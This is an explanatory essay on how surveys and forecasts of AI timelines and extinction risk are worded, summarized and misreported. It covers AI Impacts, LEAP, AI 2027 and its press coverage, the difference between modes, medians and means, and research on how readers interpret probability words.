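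Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Another possible cause is that respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or forecast when employers would adopt the machines despite an instruction not to.

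Reporting only 2047 or only 2116 hides the survey's clearest sign that respondents had no settled view. The same survey put a 50% chance on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution came in less than three years. One early result doesn't refute a median forecast, but it is a reason to treat the survey's later dates with caution.

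### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also split its respondents by the form of the question. Half gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform people at every task, respondents who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who named probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, since nobody knows which form is more accurate.

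Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, ran a similar comparison in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They asked when an AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. This is a different milestone from AGI, but it shows how the form of a question can matter. These are the median answers:

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
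|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers who answered with a probability gave a 70% chance by 2100, while those who answered with a year gave 2100 as the date by which the chance would reach 90%. The public's answers were further apart, with a 60% chance by 2100 when they gave a probability and a 90% chance by 2075 when they gave a year.

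One likely reason is that people who named years couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because it never rises above 75%. The effect on the middle of the distribution was much smaller. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two forms in the median date. AI Impacts found a twofold difference in the median date, so the size of the effect seems to vary by milestone.

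### Four questions about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways. Nearly every participant answered the general question in the first row, and each then received one of the other three at random. The results come from the journal version of the study (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and Grace's *FAQ*.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
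|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of the second row, but its median is twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested this might just be because different people answered each question and the median fell near the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation fits the 2023 results too. People favour round numbers, so when the share giving at least 10% rises from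 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The two groups differed very little, which the shares show better than the medians.

Changing the scale can have a far larger effect. In a study connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, researchers gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered without such help. Many people may therefore write 5% when they mean "very unlikely".

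AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would probably enter 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has run the direct test, which would be to repeat the lightning experiment on AI researchers.

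Reporters introduced further changes. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented the median of widely varying personal guesses as a joint finding and left out disempowerment. The article's first sentence said that AI might "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which describes the version of the question with a median of 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean. The mean on the general question was 9%, because a minority of high answers raises a mean but hardly affects a median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against taking the 5% median in its 2022 survey to mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Nearly half of the researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

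### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 a claim spread that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. It came from the 2022 survey, which 738 people took, about 17% of those invited. Only 162 of them answered the question about control. Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 people gave a probability of 10% or more.

Critics focused on the small sample, which is less of a problem than it looks. AI Impacts chose the 162 people at random from its participants, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The claim's wording was a bigger problem, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking mostly of outcomes other than literal extinction. The claim also used the question with the higher median. The median was 5% among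 another 149 people, who answered the broader question about AI advances.

Larger samples partly supported the claim. On the 2022 survey's general question, 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A year later, that share fell to 38%, but 51% of 661 people gave at least a 10% chance on the question about control. A fair summary of the 2023 results is that 38% to 51% of the researchers who responded, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

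### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which repeatedly surveys the same group of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

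Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported the panel's April and May forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

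One of the post's headings gives 2050 as the median date without saying that this assumes AGI arrives before 2100. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date around 2057. Dropping the condition therefore brings the date forward by about seven years, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

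The gap between 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 also doesn't show that experts now expect AGI three years later. The panel's milestone is easier in that it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, but it also requires most of the panel to agree that it has arrived. The institute and AI Impacts also asked different people and combined their answers differently.

A better way to detect a change of mind is to ask the same people twice. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can move just because its members change. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who were asked the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'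 from 7.50 to 7.89, so people who stayed on the panel did come to expect more from AI. Following the same people doesn't always give a clear answer, though. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined 50% date from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

Survey answers can also go out of date before anyone publishes them. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

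### AI company staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

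*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and reports that the groups mostly agreed about what AI can do now. They also saw a similar connection between automation of their own work and higher unemployment. The researchers think the gap in expectations comes largely from different experience of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and its staff may profit if investors share their expectations. The survey can't separate these explanations.

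The 91% is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that staff see a 91% chance of a Nobel-level discovery. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say they expected it. The study's growth figures are even easier to misquote, because they depend on an economic model as well as on what people said. The researchers fed each person's answers into the model, which produced median American growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. It would therefore be wrong to write that "Anthropic staff predict 17% growth".

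### Shares of people, shares of votes and probabilities

A much-quoted result from 2025 is also a share of people: 76% of respondents to a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. This is evidence of doubt about one route to AGI. Sceptics cite it as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question didn't mention dates. A researcher who expected a better method to be invented in 2027 and to produce AGI in 2029 would have been among the 76%. The result is also hard to apply to the systems of late 2026, because people can disagree about whether these are scaled-up versions of early-2025 methods or something new.

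A dispute over LEAP's first survey concerned a third kind of percentage, the share of panelists expected to choose a given scenario. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The institute's report and a forum post said the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quoted the question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

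The experts had therefore predicted how a panel would vote. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing rapid progress, 49% moderate and 28% slow. Another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance, so the answer alone doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks rapid progress is to win.

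A second problem was that the best match among the three scenarios could still be a poor one. If AI wrote the novels and did the research but cured no cancers, panelists might reasonably choose the rapid scenario even though part of it hadn't happened.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but less useful to most readers, who want to know how likely rapid progress is. Letting a panel vote makes sense because no official statistic will settle whether progress was "rapid". The 2026 question about AGI kept the vote but asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so its 80% is a probability.

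Errors can also enter when one organisation summarises another's results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's estimate of 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary gives the same 10% for the public but 18% for experts. A publisher's summary of its own survey may leave things out too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's post about when AI would beat superforecasters lacked qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it runs the platform that supplies some of those superforecasters, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

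### Before quoting a survey

The questionnaire and the methods section usually answer these questions:

- Who received an invitation, and what share of them replied?
- How many people answered this particular question, and did the organisers choose them at random?
- What exactly has to happen, and who will decide whether it has?
- What did respondents have to assume, such as uninterrupted science or arrival before 2100?
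- Did they name a year or a probability, and could they answer "never"?
- Is the figure a share of people, a predicted share of votes, or a median or mean of probabilities?
- Did another wording in the same survey give a very different answer?
- When did people answer, and had the same people answered before?

For the June panel, a reporter could write: "In spring 2026, the median expert on a forecasting panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AI can outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work. If the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert thought it was as likely to happen by 2050 as later." The shorter "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance the experts gave that the panel won't agree this century.

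## Turning a spread of dates into one date

The June panel's 2050 was a median, which is only one of the dates that can honestly be drawn from a forecast. Replacing one kind of date with another can make it look as if forecasters have changed their minds when they haven't, or make a small change look large. Several news outlets did this with *AI 2027* in the winter of 2025 to 2026, though the paper had not made the difference easy to see.

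### One belief and its dates

Suppose that at the start of January 2027 a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to take less or more than five years, so the median wait is five years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a common way to spread the probability around that median. A wait of less than half the median (2.5 years) is then as likely as a wait of more than double it (10 years), and the same holds for any other factor.

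The standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait sets the width of the spread. If it is 1 and the median wait is five years, there is about a two in three chance that the wait will be between 22 months and 13.6 years (five years divided by 2.72 and multiplied by 2.72).

If the median wait is *m* years and the standard deviation is *σ*, the curve peaks at *m* × e^(−σ²) years (the mode), and the mean wait is *m* × e^(σ²/2) years. With a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the mode is 5 × 0.368 = 1.84 years and the mean is 5 × 1.649 = 8.24 years. The chance of arrival reaches 10% after *m* × e^(−1.28σ) years and 90% after *m* × e^(1.28σ) years. The right-hand column shows the results for a forecaster with the same median and a narrower spread.

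| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | November 2028 | January 2030 |
| Median | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Mean | March 2035 | May 2033 |
| 10% chance by | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 90% chance by | January 2045 | April 2039 |
| Chance of arrival during 2027 | 5% | 1% |

The forecaster with the wider spread could truthfully tell one reporter that the most likely date is late 2028, another that there is a 50% chance by January 2032, and a third that the average of the possible dates is early 2035. Each reporter could then write that the forecaster "expects" the date they were given. In statistics, an expected value is a mean, but most people who say they expect something in a given year have probably not calculated one.

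The forecaster gives human-level AI only a 16% chance of arriving by the mode, November 2028, but a 69% chance of arriving by the mean date. "Most likely in late 2028" is an accurate description of the forecast, but someone who takes it to mean "probably by late 2028" has misunderstood it badly.

Another problem with the mean is that the mean wait becomes infinite if the forecaster allows even a 1% chance that human-level AI never arrives. A 10% chance of "never" moves the median only from January 2032 to about October 2032. That is a good reason why people who forecast AI quote medians and hardly ever means.

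An editor can also skip all these dates and name the earliest date that seems possible. In November 2026 the military news site Defense One reported in a headline that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year" (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The phrase would be accurate for both the forecaster above, who gives 2027 a 5% chance, and someone who gives it 60%.

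### Why the most likely year jumps about

Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.7 moves the mode 15 months later but leaves the median unchanged. The forecaster has become more confident and no more pessimistic about AI progress, yet a newspaper that used the mode would report a delay. Increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 moves the mode earlier, to July 2027. The least certain of these forecasters therefore has the most alarming "most likely date", despite giving only a 7% chance of arrival by then.

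Small changes can also move the modal year when two years are nearly tied. With a standard deviation of 1, the forecaster gives 2028 a 12.6% chance and 2029 a 12.5% chance. Something similar seems to have happened to Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in August 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why his modal year for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything had moved from 2027 to 2028. His chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

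The mode is still useful for choosing the year in which to set a story about the future. One defence of this choice compares it to planning a project. A person who lists every step may find that they add up to four months, but still expect the project to take six because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. The four-month version is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise, since unforeseen delays can't be described in advance. A detailed story about AI will likewise tend to place events earlier than its authors' median dates.

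### The year in the title

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and they pass human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and in the race ending AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

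Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of AI 2027 began in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. His coauthors had later medians, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the scenario's AGI date at 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, and because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. One coauthor later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee.

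Co-author Scott Alexander disclosed this in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that announced the scenario. He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested that readers think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that four in five possible futures would be slower.

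But many more people would see the title than read Alexander's post, and the scenario's own web page had no note about modes and medians until November 2025. One critic called the choice of year "a bit disingenuous" and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030, so that it would stay relevant longer and its authors' reputation would suffer less if nothing dramatic happened in 2027. One author answered that a modal year is fine if it lies between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writer is open about it. The worked example would barely meet the first condition, since its mode is at the 16th percentile. Others argued that people should hear about a grave danger that might come soon, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

 

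The choice of year was defensible, but the authors did not meet their own condition of openness. A reader who saw only the title and the story could not have learned that the lead author's median forecast was a later date.

### A delay from 2027 to 2034

By the time the authors released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025, their forecast dates had moved later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered the change fairly carefully. It correctly described 2027 as "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding, and presented the destruction of humanity as one possible outcome. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", that they were now a bit longer still, and that his own forecast was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

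The article said the original scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, then gave 2034 as the group's revised prediction. It put the delay at about three years, although those dates are seven years apart. Kokotajlo also made his remark in November, so he wasn't explaining a model released in late December. In a short bulletin on the same story, The Independent left out the phrase "most likely year" and wrote that the project had "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence by 2027.

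Inc's version, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was much less accurate. It opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In Alexander's summary of the scenario, AI has not passed human level by then and might move against people in 2030 at the earliest. The scenario was published in April 2025, which may be how the mistake arose. Inc was right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and that he gave no date for AI destroying humanity.

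The authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorted the errors they saw by outlet:

| Error, according to the authors | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with a result from the new model | Guardian, The Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
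| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Treating a result based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, The Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The last error came from the model's website, which showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, as a note in the top left corner explained. The criticism is a little harsh on The Independent, which attributed 2034 to the group's model and "around 2030" to Kokotajlo, though it did present him as explaining the model's revision. It fits Inc better, since Inc wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034. However, that row omits Inc.

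The displayed date also differed somewhat from Lifland's own forecast. In January 2026, he expected AI that matches top experts to arrive about a year and a half earlier than the model's forecast.

The website got this date by running the model once with every input set to its median. That can give a different answer from the usual kind of median, which comes from many runs with varied inputs. Suppose a project has two steps, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. Setting both steps to their median of two years gives a total of four years. But the steps can combine in nine equally likely ways, and the median of those nine totals is seven years.

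Comparing dates of the same kind makes the delay much smaller. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A year given without a month counts as the middle of that year, as it does in the authors' records.

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
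| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence as reported in The Independent | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The outlets correctly reported that the forecasters had moved their dates back, and a delay of two and a half years over nine months is news. But a reader who saw 2027 next to 2034 would have thought the forecasters had been sure of a date and then abandoned it.

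### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project called comparing a mode with a median wrong "but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". This admission is fair, since the scenario's title contained the modal year, but a reporter who wanted Kokotajlo's median from April 2025 would have had to look beyond the scenario. The project also changed the website to display results for Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

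They said they had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. A reader who had dealt with a similar case advised them to write directly to the reporters and their editors instead.

The reported delay was soon out of date. On April 2, 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues chose the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their text was more careful, but the forecasters' own title again gave a single year to anyone who read no further.

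### What each summary leaves out

The median is the best single date for most purposes. It moves only when the forecaster shifts probability from one side of it to the other, but it doesn't show the spread. The two forecasters in the first table share a median of January 2032, yet one gives an 18% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and the other gives 10%. A government that needs two years to prepare would care about that difference.

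A range restores some of the spread if the forecaster states how much probability it covers. The wider forecast gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to January 2045 and a 50% range of mid-2029 to late 2036. Without the percentages, a reader can't tell that both ranges come from the same person, and may mistake either one for the limits of what is possible. The midpoint of the 80% range is in September 2036, more than four and a half years after the median, but readers may assume that the true date is probably near that midpoint.

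Giving the chance of arrival by several fixed years avoids both problems. For the same two forecasters, the chances are:

| By the end of | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 1% |
| 2030 | 41% | 37% |
| 2035 | 72% | 80% |
| 2040 | 85% | 93% |
| 2050 | 94% | 99% |

The forecaster with the narrower spread gives a lower probability of arrival by 2030 and a higher one by 2040, which a single date could not show. Probabilities for particular years are also easy to compare with another forecaster's and to check when the year ends. But a table contains several numbers, and anyone repeating it may pick the one that suits them.

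A chart can show the full spread of dates, but its design affects which date readers notice. If it plots the chance of arrival in each year, they tend to notice the peak, which is the mode. If it plots the chance of arrival by each date, the line has no peak, and readers can find the median where it reaches 50%. The second chart is safer for a lopsided forecast, though it makes the most likely years harder to see.

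### The case for stating the whole range

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that a single number is a poor summary of any sensible AI forecast. He uses Kokotajlo as an example because people see him as a leading believer in early dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen.

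Ord gives two reasons why most people's forecasts should be about this broad. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the experts outside it are mistaken. The experts' own ranges are also broad and overlap more than their medians suggest. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

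Ord thinks much of the apparent dispute over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. Someone worried about catastrophe says that AI could transform the world within a few years, while someone more cautious says that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and Ord believes both. He also warns that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

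Ord's strongest argument concerns planning. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. They would not prepare for an early arrival, and they would pass up slow projects, such as founding a research field, that are worthwhile only if AI arrives late. Ord estimates a one in five chance that a book he might write would appear too late to matter, so it keeps 80% of its expected value.

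The argument from disagreement is most persuasive for people who can't judge the experts' reasons. A forecaster with strong new evidence can justify a narrower range than the experts' combined views would give. Even within a broad range, some dates can deserve more effort than others. One reader agreed with nearly all of Ord's argument but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because neglecting that work is riskier and the work is likely to remain useful if AI comes late. That reader gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The advice depends more on the first figure.

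"No idea when" is also too weak a summary, as Ord admits. It would apply equally to someone who gave the current presidential term a 2% chance, and a government should respond differently to 2% and 28%. Listing the probability for each term takes one sentence and preserves that difference.

Another reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, since "between 2030 and 2040" had seemed "pathetically vague". Ord thought that answer was pretty good. His suggested wording gives two points on the distribution: leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030, and they think it will probably come before 2040.

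### Comparing two forecasts

In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed his views on a podcast with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected slower progress. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The 13-year gap is not a direct measure of their disagreement, because the dates are for different events and Kokotajlo's may not be a median.

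The host made a better comparison in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge, and that either figure was high enough for the world to need a plan. It is still a real disagreement, because they were answering the same question.

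A fair comparison of two forecasts uses the chance that each gives to the same event by the same date, under the same conditions. If only single dates are available, a fair comparison matches a median with a median or a mode with a mode. Two dates can show that a forecaster has changed their mind only if both dates are that person's own.

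## Choosing words, numbers or ranges for an audience

Someone who has fairly summarized a forecast still has to put it in a form other people will understand. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how people interpret words, percentages and ranges, mostly in statements about wars, weather and official statistics. A few recent experiments have tested messages about AI.

### Words for odds

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that prepared the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the State Department's head of policy planning asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then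 asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI could have disagreed as widely about the risk, since the statement gave no probability either.

Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few expressions. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. He wanted writers to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with words such as "serious". Some colleagues objected that this gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent called these colleagues "poets" but admitted they were right about the readers.

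Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who put a percentage on each of a list of expressions. He considered a meaning agreed if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most common answer | Share within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
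| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Respondents also disagreed about what vague dates meant. "The next few years" meant two to three years to 19% of them, two to four years to 30%, and two to five years to 34%. Policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did to the same expressions, so officials may have thought the danger was smaller than analysts intended. Wark's survey was informal, and he suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions hadn't replied, so the real disagreement may have been larger. Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning of a "meaningful risk" in "the very near term" was vague about both probability and date.

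### Numbers beside words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words in a table in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the words as defined. They asked 223 volunteers recruited around the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability the IPCC intended in each. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

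| Term | Official meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped much less. The misreadings were often large. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

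For AI risk, the result for "very unlikely" is the most worrying. If a scientist dismisses the danger of extinction as "very unlikely", a typical reader may think the chance is one in three. Awkward wording may explain part of the result, because the researchers had rewritten some sentences to include negative terms, as in "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". However, they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

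*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words brought their readings closer to the official meanings. Translation can add to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were more varied and further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were.

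Better definitions of probability terms would help only a little. Budescu and his colleagues set new boundaries for four terms based on how Americans ordinarily used them, then tested those boundaries against answers from British and Australian readers. About 40% of answers matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readers would still have misunderstood the terms, which is a good reason to print the number each time.

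Readers also notice how precise the numbers are. In the Illinois experiment, volunteers who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" thought the phrase was meant to cover 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. Budescu and his colleagues concluded that a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "9% to 11%" will convey more confidence than the evidence supports.

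### A percentage of what?

A number can be misunderstood too. In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

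Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed the forecasts for not saying what the 30% was a percentage of. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that taking Prozac would give them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients had such problems. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies.

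Misunderstanding the rain forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. Whichever meaning they had chosen, on average they would take an umbrella at a 51% to 56% chance of rain. A similar mistake about AI could matter more. Someone who hears "a 10% chance of catastrophe" might think that a tenth of humanity will die, or that a tenth of researchers expect a disaster.

Election forecasts can mislead because a candidate's chance of winning and expected share of the vote are both percentages. If a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-way race to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. Anyone who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported experiments in which win probabilities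 confused many people and made them more certain of the result. Readers can misinterpret percentages from AI surveys in the same way.

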